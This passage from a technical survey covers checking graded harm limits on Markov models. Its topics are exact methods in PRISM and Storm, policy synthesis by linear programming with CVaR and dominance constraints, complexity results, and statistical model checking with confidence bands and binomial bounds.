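All these methods require harm to be measured in whole numbers. If the harms are 0.5, 2 and 7.5, multiplying them by 2 makes them whole numbers without any error. If harm is continuous, such as the amount of gas released, the modeller can choose a unit δ and round the harm of each step of a run up to the next multiple of δ.

Rounding up is safe because it never makes a run less harmful. The rounded model's exceedance curve is never below the true curve, so if the rounded model satisfies a limit line, CVaR cap or dominance constraint, the true model does too. Ji and colleagues use the same rounding in a proof, where they show that over T steps it adds less than Tδ to the total. With 100 harmful steps and δ = 0.01, the total rises by less than 1, so the rounded P(H ≥ 10) is at most the true P(H ≥ 9). Rounding to the nearest whole number can understate harm,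 since a thousand leaks of 0.4 would add nothing to the total.

In their main method, Ji and colleagues work without a grid by calculating the first few moments of the total (the averages of R, R², R³ and so on), solving one system of linear equations for each. They then fit a mixture of smooth curves, called Erlang distributions, to those moments. They tested the method on seven models with 13 to 2,899 states and compared each fit with a million simulated runs. On the largest model, every fit took less than five seconds on a laptop.

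The fits are much too rough for rare harms. The largest gap between the fitted and simulated probabilities of staying below a given total ranged from 0.05 to 0.17. Even a gap of 0.05 is 500 times the limit on disasters in the running example. Using more moments and components reduced this gap on one model from 0.17 to 0.07, but not steadily, because the fitting procedure sometimes settled on a poor solution. Ji and colleagues report gaps of up to 0.42 for histograms built with Elsayed-Aly and colleagues' approach. The forward method for Markov chains guarantees far smaller errors, so the histograms' gaps presumably come from the coarse cost levels of the alternative method.

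The moments themselves are more useful for graded limits, because they give guaranteed bounds without any fitting. For any positive whole number n,

P(H ≥ x) ≤ E[Hⁿ] / xⁿ.

For the plant at severity 100, the first moment gives a bound of 0.000198, the second 0.0001008 and the third 0.00009985. The third bound is below the disaster limit of 0.0001, so it proves that the plant meets that limit. Computing it takes only three systems of equations and no harm counter. At severity 10, the best of the three bounds is 0.00198, about twice the limit of 0.001, although the true probability is a tenth of the limit. Ji and colleagues use a sharper bound of this kind as a first test and use the fitted distribution only if the bound is inconclusive. For a safety limit, an exact calculation would be a better second step.

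### Large harm numbers

Large harm values can make exact checking infeasible even for a small chain. Ummels and Baier's algorithm for Markov chains runs in pseudo-polynomial time, so its running time grows with the largest harm value itself, not just with the number of digits needed to write it. A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 levels if harm is recorded in whole numbers, but about a million if it is recorded to four decimal places.

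Ummels and Baier cite a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a Markov chain reaches its goal within a cost bound with more than a given probability, when the bound and the probability are written in binary. No known algorithm solves any NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the length of the input, so a running time that grows faster than that may be unavoidable.

Exact checking becomes difficult when total harm H can take many different values. Suppose a chain has 50 steps, and step i independently adds harm a_i with probability one half and no harm otherwise. Then P(H ≥ x) is the number of subsets of the 50 harms whose sum is at least x, divided by 2⁵⁰. If the harms are small whole numbers, many subsets share the same sum, and the verifier can group them. But if each harm has 15 digits, almost every subset may have its own sum, and grouping saves little.

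A regulator can avoid most of this by choosing a coarse severity scale. The limits in the running example differ tenfold from tier to tier, so there is little reason to record the harm of a disaster to the nearest hundredth of a minor injury. The modeller can also use a larger δ, as long as they round upwards and the system has enough margin to absorb the rounding.

### Precision for small probabilities

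A limit of one in a million is as small as the default precision of many calculations, including Storm's, which Volk and colleagues give as 10⁻⁶. They show that with a looser precision of 0.1, the calculated probability of winning the board game fell from 0.631 to 0.582. A similar error in a probability of harm would make the system look safer than it is.

The usual method, value iteration, tends to underestimate the probability because it starts at zero and approaches the true value from below, step by step. Hensel and colleagues warn that the stopping rule in most tools doesn't guarantee that the result is within the stated precision.

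Suppose a plant runs until a job is finished. In each hour the job finishes with probability 0.001, a disaster ends the run with probability 0.0000002, and otherwise the run continues. The probability of a disaster is 0.0000002/0.0010002, or about 0.0002, twice the limit in the running example. Value iteration gives an estimate of 0.0000002 after its first step. If the rule is to stop when the estimate changes by less than 10⁻⁶, the calculation ends there, with an estimate 500 times smaller than the limit. A rule based on the relative change stops after about 6,900 steps, with a result that is 0.1% too low. Even that error could matter for the randomising agent, which has a margin of only 0.17% at severity 100.

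Interval iteration solves this problem by running a second sequence that starts at 1 and descends, so the true value always lies between the two. In this example, the gap shrinks to 10⁻⁶ after about 13,800 steps and to 10⁻⁹ after about 20,700, so a thousandfold gain in precision takes only about 50% more steps. A verifier should compare the upper value with the limit. Storm offers interval iteration and two newer methods with the same kind of guarantee, and Hensel and colleagues found that they take only slightly longer.

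Cost-bounded queries need special care with precision because the verifier computes the exceedance probability by subtracting P(H ≤ 99), which is close to 1, from 1. An error of 10⁻⁶ is negligible relative to P(H ≤ 99) but may be larger than the exceedance probability. For a limit of one in a million, an absolute precision of 10⁻⁸ would keep the error to 1% of the limit.

Ordinary floating-point arithmetic adds rounding errors because it can't represent numbers such as 1/10 exactly. The error for 1/10 is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, but such errors can accumulate, and the methods with guaranteed bounds still use this arithmetic. Storm can calculate with exact fractions instead. One of its techniques finds an approximate solution, converts it to nearby fractions, and checks whether they satisfy the equations exactly. If they don't, it tries again with higher precision. Exact fractions can become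 very long, so this option suits small models and cases close to a limit.

### What PRISM and Storm accept

PRISM and Storm both calculate reachability probabilities and expected totals directly, and Storm can read models in PRISM's language. In that language, the modeller can unfold a model by declaring a variable such as `harm : [0..100] init 0` and adding an update such as `(harm' = min(100, harm + 1))` to each harmful step. Each tier of a threshold list is then an ordinary reachability query. If the modeller leaves the update out of a harmful step, the system will look safer than it is.

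Storm lets users attach harm as a cost instead of using a counter. Hensel and colleagues list cost-bounded queries and quantiles among the features it supports for Markov chains. Storm is under active development, and *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) uses version 1.13.0 as its baseline, including the exact solver for one group of benchmarks.

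Hensel and colleagues' list of features does not include CVaR or dominance constraints. An engineer can add them with a short script that runs one query for each harm level, computes the mean with another query, and compares the sums with the benchmark. For PRISM, Elsayed-Aly and colleagues wrote a prototype extension that evaluates CVaR as a query, and PRISM's *Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking* page links to its source code. An engineer still needs a script to compare the resulting distribution with a limit line or a benchmark. A mistake in either script can invalidate the result as easily as a mistake in the model, so each script needs testing on a chain small enough to solve by hand.

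## Exact model checking when the policy is left open

If an MDP leaves the agent's choices open, a verifier can check whether every policy meets the harm specification or whether at least one does. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2024) lists user inputs and unknown environments among the things that open choices can represent. The guarantee must hold for every policy when workers, attackers or an untrusted AI agent make the choices, but one policy that meets the specification is enough when the designer makes them, as long as the system then follows that policy.

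### Checking every policy

Checking every policy splits into separate problems. All policies meet a threshold list exactly when the highest probability that any policy can produce at each tier is within that tier's limit:

max over policies of P(H ≥ s_k) ≤ p_k for k = 1, …, n.

Each line is an ordinary worst-case reachability problem on the unfolded model, and the worst policy can differ between tiers. In the four-hour plant, the worst policy is "always vent" for minor injuries and "always hold" for disasters, and each exceeds the limit for its tier.

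The second-order dominance check splits in the same way, into one worst-case expected excess for each benchmark severity η. "Always vent" breaks the limit at η = 0, because its mean harm is 0.0298 and the benchmark's is 0.028. "Always hold" breaks the limit at η = 10, where its expected excess is 0.0134 and the benchmark's is 0.0090.

The verifier can ignore randomised policies in these checks. If an agent picks between two policies at random, its exceedance probabilities and expected excesses are averages of the two policies' values, so they can't be higher than those of the worse policy.

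### Finding one policy that meets every limit

When the designer chooses the policy, the limits can't be checked one at a time, because a single policy has to meet all of them. Suppose an agent has only two policies. The accident policy causes harm of 10 with probability 0.0015, and the disaster policy causes harm of 100 with probability 0.00015. Neither causes any other harm.

| | P(H ≥ 1) | P(H ≥ 10) | P(H ≥ 100) | Mean harm |
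|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | none |
| Accident policy | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Disaster policy | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.015 |
| Fair coin flip between them | 0.000825 | 0.000825 | 0.000075 | 0.015 |

The accident policy breaks the limit on serious accidents and the disaster policy breaks the limit on disasters, but a fair coin flip between them meets all three limits. So does choosing the accident policy with any probability between 0.34 and 0.62.

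Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) study this kind of problem in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*. A percentile query lists several values, each with a required probability, and the task is to find one policy that meets them all. For example, a journey might have to take less than a given time in half of all cases and less than a longer time in 95% of them. The query constrains the probability of each condition separately, not the probability that all of them hold in the same run. They show that some queries need a randomised policy. In their example, one action leads to a payoff of 1 in the first of two dimensions and the other action leads to a payoff of 1 in the second. If each dimension must reach one half with probability at least one half, the policy must choose each action with equal probability.

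### Whether a specification should allow a coin flip

It seems odd to reject two policies and accept a random choice between them. The coin flip's expected disutility is the average of the two policies' values, so under any given disutility function, at least one of the rejected policies is no worse than the coin flip. The accident policy is better than the coin flip if a disaster is more than ten times as bad as a serious accident, and the disaster policy is better if it is less than ten times as bad.

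The case for allowing the coin flip is that people disagree about how bad a disaster is. If we ignore minor injuries, the accident policy is worse than the benchmark for anyone who thinks a disaster is less than 6 times as bad as a serious accident, and the disaster policy is worse than the benchmark for anyone who thinks a disaster is more than 18 times as bad. The coin flip is no worse than the benchmark for either group, so both can accept it as a compromise, even though each would prefer a different policy.

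A specification also has to state when the coin is flipped. If the agent flips it for each run, 10,000 runs lead on average to 7.5 serious accidents and 0.75 disasters. If the developer instead flips it once, when installing the agent, the plant will average either 15 serious accidents or 1.5 disasters per 10,000 runs from then on. Anyone who knows the result of the flip also knows which limit the plant is breaking. The same problem arises if many copies of the agent share one random seed. A regulator who accepts randomised policies should therefore require an independent choice in each run.

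Banning randomised policies would not prevent this kind of trade. A plant agent could vent only if the pressure rises in the second hour and hold if it rises at any other time. Its probability of causing any harm would be 0.0099995 and its probability of a disaster 0.0000995, so it would meet all three limits without randomising. Holding is equally dangerous in every hour, so the hour of the rise serves only as a source of randomness.

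Banning randomisation could also make policies harder to store. Křetínský and Meggendorfer describe a three-state model in which a deterministic policy may have to count an exponentially large number of steps before changing its action. A randomised policy can achieve the same result by changing its action with a small probability after each step. Their example concerns the average reward over an endless run.

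### Linear programming with visit frequencies

The search for one policy among infinitely many becomes a linear programme if the unknowns are visit frequencies. A visit frequency is the expected number of times in a run that the agent takes a given action in a given state of the unfolded model. These frequencies must balance, because a run leaves each state as often as it enters it, except where the run ends.

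For the four-hour plant, let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the probabilities that the pressure rises in hours 1, 2 and 3 and the agent responds by venting. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the same for holding. A run that has already included a venting is in a different state of the unfolded model, so v₃ and w₃ cover only runs without an earlier venting, and v₃′ and w₃′ cover the others. The balance equations are

v₁ + w₁ = 0.01

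v₂ + w₂ = 0.0099

v₃ + w₃ = 0.01 (0.9801 + 0.995 w₁)

v₃′ + w₃′ = 0.01 v₁.

The bracket in the third equation is the probability that the plant is normal after two hours with no harm so far. This happens if the pressure never rose (probability 0.99² = 0.9801), or if it rose in the first hour and the agent held successfully.

Holding bursts a vessel with probability 0.005, so the limits on minor injuries and disasters become

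v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + 0.005 (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) ≤ 0.01

0.005 (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₃′) ≤ 0.0001.

The limit on serious accidents is redundant because it has the same left side as the limit on disasters and is looser. Each expected excess is also a weighted sum of these unknowns. For example, the expected excess over 10 is 0.45 (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) + 0.455 w₃′, because a burst exceeds 10 by 90, or by 91 after a venting. A second-order constraint therefore adds one linear inequality for each benchmark severity, and a limit line adds one for each harm level a run can reach.

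Since the objective and constraints are linear, standard software can find the policy that meets the limits with the lowest mean harm. One solution has v₂ = 0.0098005 and w₂ = 0.0000995, with no venting in response to a rise in any other hour. Dividing v₂ by v₂ + w₂ gives the probability of venting if the pressure rises in the second hour, which is 0.99. Otherwise the policy holds. Its mean harm is 0.01980. If the programme had no solution, no policy could meet the limits, whatever memory or randomness it used.

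### Haskell and Jain's programme for endless runs

Haskell and Jain use linear programming for dominance constraints on systems that run for ever. Their unknowns x(s, a) are the long-run shares of steps that the system spends taking action a in state s. Their main results concern rewards, but they also state the problem for costs. With finitely many states, actions and benchmark severities, the cost version is as follows:

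minimise Σ c(s, a) x(s, a), subject to

Σ_a x(j, a) = Σ P(j | s, a) x(s, a) for every state j,

Σ x(s, a) = 1 and x(s, a) ≥ 0,

Σ (z(s, a) − η)+ x(s, a) ≤ E[(Y − η)+] for every benchmark severity η.

Here c is a cost to minimise, such as lost production; z is the harm in one step; and P(j | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to j. Without the last line, this is a standard programme for minimising long-run average cost.

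Every linear programme has a companion problem, its dual, whose unknowns are weights on the constraints. Here the dual assigns a weight λ(η) ≥ 0 to each benchmark severity η, and these weights define a convex disutility function, u(z) = Σ λ(η)(z − η)+. The best policy under the dominance constraint also minimises the long-run average of c + u(z) when that constraint is removed. A regulator who supplies a benchmark therefore doesn't have to choose a disutility function, because solving the programme produces one.

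Because the constraint applies to harm per step, it doesn't account for how harm adds up within a run. Suppose each run lasts 100 hours and two plants both cause harm of 1 in 1% of hours. In one plant, the harmful hours occur independently, so fewer than one run in 10 million has a total of 10 or more. In the other, 1% of runs have harm in every hour, for a total of 100, and the rest have none. Haskell and Jain's constraint gives the same result for both plants. Their discounted version, which gives later steps less weight, has the same limitation because it adds up the shortfall in each step instead of measuring the shortfall of the total.

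A modeller can adapt the programme to total harm by unfolding the model and assigning each run's total harm to its last step, after which a new run begins. If every run lasts T steps, only one step in T is assigned any harm, so the right side of the dominance constraint becomes E[(Y − η)+]/T.

If there are too many states to list, Haskell and Jain suggest approximating the dual with a small number of unknowns and checking only a random sample of its constraints. They cite a bound under which about 60,000 samples are enough for 20 unknowns, if the solution may violate 1% of the constraints and the method may fail once in 1,000 attempts. This can help find a promising policy, but a verifier still has to check the policy separately.

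### Why a single CVaR cap is not linear

A coin flip between two policies that meet a threshold list also meets the list, but this is not true of a CVaR cap. Suppose a steady policy causes harm of 2.8 in every run and a gambling policy causes harm of 100 with probability 0.00028. Each has a CVaR of 2.8 at a tail share of 1%. Under a fair coin flip between them, the worst 1% of outcomes includes disasters with probability 0.00014 and harms of 2.8 with probability 0.00986. Hence

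CVaR = (100 × 0.00014 + 2.8 × 0.00986) / 0.01 = 4.16.

Mixing two policies that each meet a cap of 2.8 can therefore produce one that exceeds it. No set of linear inequalities on the visit frequencies can express such a cap, because any average of two solutions to linear inequalities is also a solution.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gets round this problem. A policy meets the cap c if η + E[(H − η)+]/α ≤ c for at least one level η, and for a fixed η this inequality is linear. The steady policy satisfies it only at η = 2.8, where the left-hand side is 5.5 for the gambling policy. A solver can therefore run a separate linear programme for each level. If harm takes whole-number values up to 100, there are at most 101 programmes, and a solution to any of them gives a policy that meets the cap. Two caps at different tail shares each need their own level, so there are up to 10,201 combinations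 to try. Second-order dominance, which is a cap at every tail share, needs only one programme because its inequalities are already linear.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer use this approach to find policies that satisfy limits on the mean, value-at-risk and CVaR together. They guess the value-at-risk and then solve a linear programme. In one of their examples, restated for harm, an agent chooses between a certain harm of 5 and a gamble with a 0.1 probability of a harm of 10. The mean harm must be at most 4, and the CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes must be at most 8. The certain harm breaks the limit on the mean, and the gamble breaks the limit on CVaR, with a value of 10. An agent that takes the certain harm with probability 0.75 and the gamble otherwise meets both limits, with a mean of 4 and a CVaR of 7.5.

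If the only limit is a CVaR cap, randomising between policies never helps. The CVaR of a mixture is at least the average of the policies' CVaRs, because the mixture uses a single η for all of them.

### The worst CVaR over all policies

To check that every policy meets a CVaR cap, the verifier needs the highest CVaR that any policy can cause. If harm can't exceed some value M, this is

max over policies of CVaR_α(H) = min over η of { η + W(η)/α },

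where W(η) is the highest expected excess over η that any policy can cause. Each W(η) is the answer to a standard worst-case problem on the unfolded model.

The left side can't exceed the right, because for any policy every choice of η gives an upper bound on its CVaR. Equality follows from a minimax theorem, which lets us swap the maximum and minimum. The theorem applies because the expression is linear in the visit frequencies and convex in η, and because η only needs to range from 0 to M. As with a single policy, one η that gives a bound no higher than the cap is enough for a proof.

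Unlike the check of a threshold list, this one must consider randomised policies. For an agent that can choose between the steady and gambling policies, the minimum is at η ≈ 2.77 and the worst CVaR is about 5.5, almost twice that of either policy alone. The agent reaches it by following the steady policy in just under 1% of runs and gambling in the rest. Disasters then make up part of the worst 1% of runs, and harms of 2.8 make up the remainder. Testing only the two deterministic policies would wrongly suggest that CVaR can't exceed 2.8.

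### How hard the problems are

How hard it is to find a policy depends mainly on how the model measures harm. If severity means the worst single event in a run, the model needs no harm counter, only a record of the highest tier reached so far. Randour and colleagues solve such queries in polynomial time for any number of tiers. They use a similar idea for nested targets, where each set of target states contains the one before. They make one copy of the model for each target, plus one more, and a run moves to another copy when it reaches a new target.

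Tracking total harm requires a counter. For non-negative weights and a single target, Randour and colleagues' algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the model but pseudo-polynomial in the thresholds. Even one threshold makes the problem PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory. The tiers in the running example end at 100, so counting adds only modest computation. The amount of computation grows quickly if each kind of harm needs its own counter, because two counters from 0 to 100 have 10,201 combinations and three have more than a million.

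CVaR is easier to check when each run receives a single value at its end. Křetínský and Meggendorfer call this weighted reachability and show that the check takes polynomial time when there is only one kind of harm. An unfolded model has this form because its final states record the total harm, but the time is then polynomial in the size of the unfolded model.

Finding a policy that meets CVaR caps on several kinds of harm is NP-hard, because the caps can force the agent to pick one of two options without randomizing. At a tail share of 20%, a certain harm of 5 and a 10% chance of harm 10 both have a CVaR of 5, but a fair coin flip between them has a CVaR of 6.25. A cap of 5 rules out any mixture of the two. Křetínský and Meggendorfer attach one such choice and cap to each variable of a logical formula, so that finding a suitable policy means finding values that make the formula true. For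 any fixed number of harms, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

*Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* directly addresses the CVaR of total cost until a run reaches its goal. It gives two exact methods, one based on linear programming and the other on value iteration. Both take exponential time in the worst case, and the best policy may need exponential memory. In the paper's example, each step costs 1 and the agent must choose between a safe action and one that is faster on average but riskier. Once a run has lasted long enough that it is certain to be among the worst share, only its expected remaining cost matters, so the faster action is better. If the run is certain to finish before the value-at-risk, the choice makes no difference. The safe action is best for runs near the value-at-risk, and the agent may have to count exponentially many steps to recognise them.

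All this assumes that harm never falls during a run. If later benefits can cancel earlier harm, the model has negative weights and the problem becomes much harder. Piribauer and Baier prove that an algorithm for optimal threshold probabilities or CVaR in such models would also solve the Positivity problem, which has been open for decades. That problem is to decide whether every term is at least zero in a sequence where each term is a fixed linear combination of earlier terms, as in the Fibonacci sequence. Such an algorithm may still exist, but finding one would require a major advance in number theory.

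Randour and colleagues prove that no algorithm can answer every percentile query when there are four kinds of weight and weights can be negative. In their proof, the agent must simulate a simple computer, and the query has a solution exactly when that computer never halts.

| How the model measures harm | Limits | Difficulty of finding a policy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single event | Several tiers, one kind of harm | Polynomial | Randour and colleagues |
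| Total, never negative | Several tiers, one kind of harm | Polynomial in the model, but grows with the thresholds; PSPACE-hard | Randour and colleagues |
| Total, never negative | Tiers for several kinds of harm | Polynomial in the model, exponential in the query; PSPACE-hard | Randour and colleagues |
| Total with negative weights | Tiers for four kinds of harm | Undecidable | Randour and colleagues |
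| Total with negative weights | One threshold or one CVaR cap | Positivity-hard | Piribauer and Baier |
| One value at the end, or long-run average | Mean, value-at-risk and CVaR, one kind of harm | Polynomial | Křetínský and Meggendorfer |
| One value at the end | The same for several kinds of harm | NP-complete; polynomial for a fixed number of harms | Křetínský and Meggendorfer |
| Long-run average | Mean and CVaR, several kinds of harm | NP-hard; polynomial memory is enough | Křetínský and Meggendorfer |
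| Total until a goal, positive costs | Lowest possible CVaR | Known exact methods take exponential time | *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* |

The results for negative weights apply to runs of unlimited length. With a fixed time horizon, only finitely many totals are possible, so unfolding still gives an exact answer, though the unfolded model may be very large. A regulator can avoid the problem by not letting later benefits offset earlier harm.

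### Nested one-step risk measures

Some methods avoid the harm counter by applying a risk measure at every step instead of once to the total. Cubuktepe and Topcu (2018), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures*, write this nested form as

ρ₀( c₀ + ρ₁( c₁ + ρ₂( c₂ + … ) ) ),

where c_t is the cost at step t and ρ_t is a risk measure, such as CVaR, applied to what can happen next. The analyst can work backwards from the end of the run, and the best policy needs no memory of the harm so far. Cubuktepe and Topcu themselves use a measure from psychology that inflates small probabilities, as people tend to do. One of the weighting functions they consider treats a probability of 0.0001 as if it were about 0.025.

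A nested measure depends on when danger becomes apparent as well as on how much harm results. Suppose a plant becomes strained with probability 0.1, and a strained plant then bursts with probability 0.1, causing harm of 100. The total harm is 100 with probability 0.01, so its CVaR at a tail share of 10% is 10. Nested CVaR is calculated step by step, starting from the last. Once the plant is strained, the worst 10% of outcomes are all bursts, so the risk there is 100. At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes all lead to the strained plant, so the overall risk is also 100. For a plant that bursts without warning in a single step, with the same total probability of 0.01, the nested value is only 10. The two plants have the same exceedance curve, so no limit on that curve can distinguish them.

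The nested value can also be lower than the CVaR of the total. Suppose a run is equally likely to enter state A, which causes harm of 100 with probability 0.25 and none otherwise, or state B, which always causes harm of 60. At a tail share of 50%, the nested method assigns a risk of 50 to A and 60 to B. B is the worse half, so the nested value is 60. But the worst half of all outcomes consists of harm of 100 with probability 0.125 and harm of 60 with probability 0.375, so the CVaR of the total is 70. A verifier that finds a nested value of 60 has therefore not shown that the system meets a cap of 60 on the CVaR of total harm.

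## Statistical checking from simulated runs

Exact methods have to account for every state of the world model, which becomes impossible when there are too many. Statistical model checking instead simulates many independent runs of the model, records the harm in each, and uses the sample to bound the true distribution of harm. It works with any program that can generate runs, and its memory use doesn't depend on the number of states. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) points out that rare events hinder simulation but not exhaustive methods. A graded harm specification is hard to check by simulation because it is strictest about the rarest outcomes.

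### What a confidence level promises

If 8 of 100,000 runs end in disaster, the estimate of P(H ≥ 100) is 0.00008, but the true probability may be higher. The tester therefore reports an upper bound with a confidence level 1 − δ, usually 95%. Whatever the true distribution, at most a share δ of tests done this way produce a bound below the true probability. The confidence level describes the testing procedure, so a 95% level does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

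Many tools report confidence levels that their methods don't guarantee. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the default methods for estimating probabilities. It found that 5 of 8 tools used a valid method when the number of runs was fixed, but only 2 of 10 did when the tool chose the number. The usual fault is to assume that the sample average follows a normal distribution. In one test model, an outcome with probability 1 in 1,000 dominated the mean, and the textbook 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true mean only about 39% of the time. In the other 61% of tests, the outcome never occurred (0.999^500 = 0.61), so the interval didn't reflect it, a problem that rare disasters also cause.

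### The DKW band

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives a valid bound on the whole distribution at once. After k independent runs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true exceedance curve differs from the sample's by at most

Δ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2k) )

at every severity. The inequality assumes only that the runs are independent and follow the same distribution.

| Runs, k | Half-width Δ at 95% confidence |
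|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 |
| 18,400 | 0.01 |
| 1.84 million | 0.001 |
| 184 million | 0.0001 |

A single band can check every form of graded limit. If the true curve lies inside the band, then P(H ≥ x) is at most the sample's value plus Δ for every x. A tester can compare this upper curve with each tier of a threshold list, with a limit line or with a benchmark's exceedance curve. If harm can't exceed a known cap M, adding up the area to the right of η also gives

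E[(H − η)+] ≤ (sample average of (H − η)+) + (M − η)Δ,

which is what second-order dominance requires. All these conclusions follow from the same event, that the true curve lies inside the band, and can be wrong only if that event fails. The tester therefore doesn't have to split δ among them, and can even choose the limits after seeing the data.

However, the band is equally wide everywhere, which makes it inefficient for rare harms. With Δ = 0.0001, a system can pass the test for the disaster limit of 0.0001 only if none of the 184 million runs ends in disaster. System A, whose true probability is 0.00008, would have about 15,000 disasters in those runs. To show that system A meets the limit, the tester would have to reduce Δ to 0.00002, which takes 4.6 billion runs. Since only the upper side of the band matters, the tester can replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), but this saves less than a fifth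 of the runs.

Second-order dominance is no easier to check. With M = 100 and Δ = 0.0001, the margin on the expected excess over 10 is 90 × 0.0001 = 0.009, which is the benchmark's entire allowance. The tester also has to know M from the model, because no finite sample can rule out a larger harm that hasn't yet occurred. If there is no largest harm, simulation alone can't verify the line 0.01/x, because the line approaches zero but the upper edge of the band never falls below Δ.

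### The implementation in MODES

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, added quantiles and CVaR to MODES, the simulator in the Modest Toolset verification package. They believed no earlier statistical model checker had gone beyond means, although *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) had already used the DKW inequality to bound the risk that a system violates a formal requirement. MODES can also export the sample's distribution function and its confidence band, so an engineer can compare them with a limit line in a spreadsheet.

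They tried the method on three standard models, estimating the number of draws in a coupon-collecting problem with 17 billion states, the time to elect a leader in a leader-election protocol with 4,244 states, and the time spent in danger in an embedded control system with 8,548 states. Each cell below gives the estimate followed by its confidence interval.

| Model | Runs | Mean | 0.3-quantile | CVaR of the lowest 30% |
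|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon | 100 | 13.11 [10.08, ∞) | 10 [9, 11] | 8.90 [4.56, 10.14] |
| Coupon | 1,000 | 12.90 [11.82, ∞) | 10 [10, 11] | 8.71 [7.28, 9.21] |
| Leader election | 100 | 1.17 [0.89, ∞) | 1 [1, 1] | 1.00 [0.55, 1.00] |
| Embedded | 100 | 0.35, no interval | 0.13 [0.10, 0.20] | 0.35, no interval |
| Embedded | 1,000 | 0.33, no interval | 0.17 [0.15, 0.19] | 0.33, no interval |

The coupon model's size was no obstacle because a simulator follows only one run at a time. The leader-election row shows how the band produces an interval. With 100 runs, Δ is 0.136 at 95% confidence. The lower bound on CVaR assumes that 13.6% of outcomes are 0, the smallest possible value, and that the rest of the lowest 30% are 1, which gives (0.3 − 0.136)/0.3 = 0.55.

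The CVaR estimates for the embedded model can't be right. The average of the lowest 30% of outcomes can't exceed the 0.3-quantile, but the estimate is 0.35 and the quantile is 0.13. Both CVaR estimates equal the mean, so the tool may have reported the mean instead.

### Why CVaR of harm needs a cap

This version of CVaR averages the lowest outcomes, which suits rewards because low rewards are bad. If rewards can't be negative, the lower bound uses zero as the smallest possible reward, and the upper bound is finite with enough runs even if rewards have no maximum. For harm, CVaR should average the highest outcomes instead. The band allows an unseen share Δ of runs to have any amount of harm, so this CVaR has a finite upper bound only if harm has a known cap M.

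To find the extra slack, recall that CVaR is the area under the exceedance curve, cut off at height α, divided by α. Raising the curve by Δ adds at most Δ at each severity between 0 and M. The area therefore grows by at most MΔ, and CVaR by at most

MΔ/α.

Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give a slightly sharper form. With Ĥ for harm in the sample,

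CVaR_α(H) ≤ (1 − Δ/α) CVaR_{α−Δ}(Ĥ) + (Δ/α) M.

The tester assumes that a share Δ of all runs causes the maximum harm, M, and fills the rest of the tail from the sample. If Δ is at least α, the bound is M, so the test gives no information about CVaR.

Suppose the sample matches system A exactly, with M = 100, α = 0.1% and Δ = 0.0001. The average harm over the worst 0.09% of the sample is 17, so the bound is 0.9 × 17 + 0.1 × 100 = 25.3. This exceeds the cap of 19, though system A's true CVaR is 15.4. Even with a one-sided band, bringing the bound down to 19 would take about 1.1 billion runs.

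A bound made specifically for CVaR needs far fewer runs. Pariente and Indelman quote an inequality by Brown in which the slack is M√(5 ln(3/δ)/(αk)). Because α is inside the square root, the slack grows more slowly as the tail share shrinks, and about 16 million runs would be enough for system A. At a tail share of 0.1%, Brown's bound is tighter than later bounds of the band type, although Pariente and Indelman describe the later ones as tighter. Brown's inequality requires a continuous distribution, which the tester can ensure by adding a tiny random amount to each run's harm. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) improves the bound further by essentially replacing the range of harm under the square root with CVaR itself.

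An assumption about how fast the tail falls can replace a cap. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) derives bounds for distributions whose tails fall at least exponentially fast. Testers can't confirm such an assumption from the runs, since it concerns harms more extreme than any in the sample.

### Testing one limit by counting

For a single severity, the tester can simply count the runs that reach it. The count follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson method can find the largest probability compatible with it. If no run out of k reaches the severity, a system with true probability p had a chance of (1 − p)^k of producing that result. Setting this equal to δ gives

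k = ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

For p = 0.0001 and 95% confidence, k is about 30,000, or about 1/6,000 of the number of runs the band needs. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/p, compared with 1/p² for a band of half-width p. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for synthesising control policies, relies on a similar theorem. Under that theorem, if the method's checking algorithm finds no counterexample, the probability of a violation is below a chosen limit with a chosen confidence.

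If some disasters do occur, the tester needs more runs to stay below the limit.

| Disasters observed | Runs needed for a limit of 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 |

A test that allows no disasters needs relatively few runs, but it rejects most systems that are only slightly safer than required. System A would pass such a test with 30,000 runs only 9% of the time, while a system with a disaster probability of 0.00001 would pass it 74% of the time. To give System A a 90% chance of passing, the test would need about 2 million runs and would have to allow up to 176 disasters.

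### Several limits and repeated looks

A tester who wants upper bounds at three severities to hold simultaneously can give each a third of δ. A limit of 0.0001 then requires ln(3/0.05)/0.0001, or about 41,000 runs, if no run exceeds the severity in question, and the same runs can be used for all three limits. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of limits, so a hundred limits would need about 76,000 runs.

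A tester who reports only whether the system passes the whole list doesn't need to split the 5% error rate among the limits. An unsafe system exceeds at least one limit, and to pass the list it must pass the test for that limit, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same argument works for a limit line if the tester applies a separate binomial test at every severity. A simultaneous band is still useful for reporting the whole curve, calculating CVaR, and choosing a different limit afterwards.

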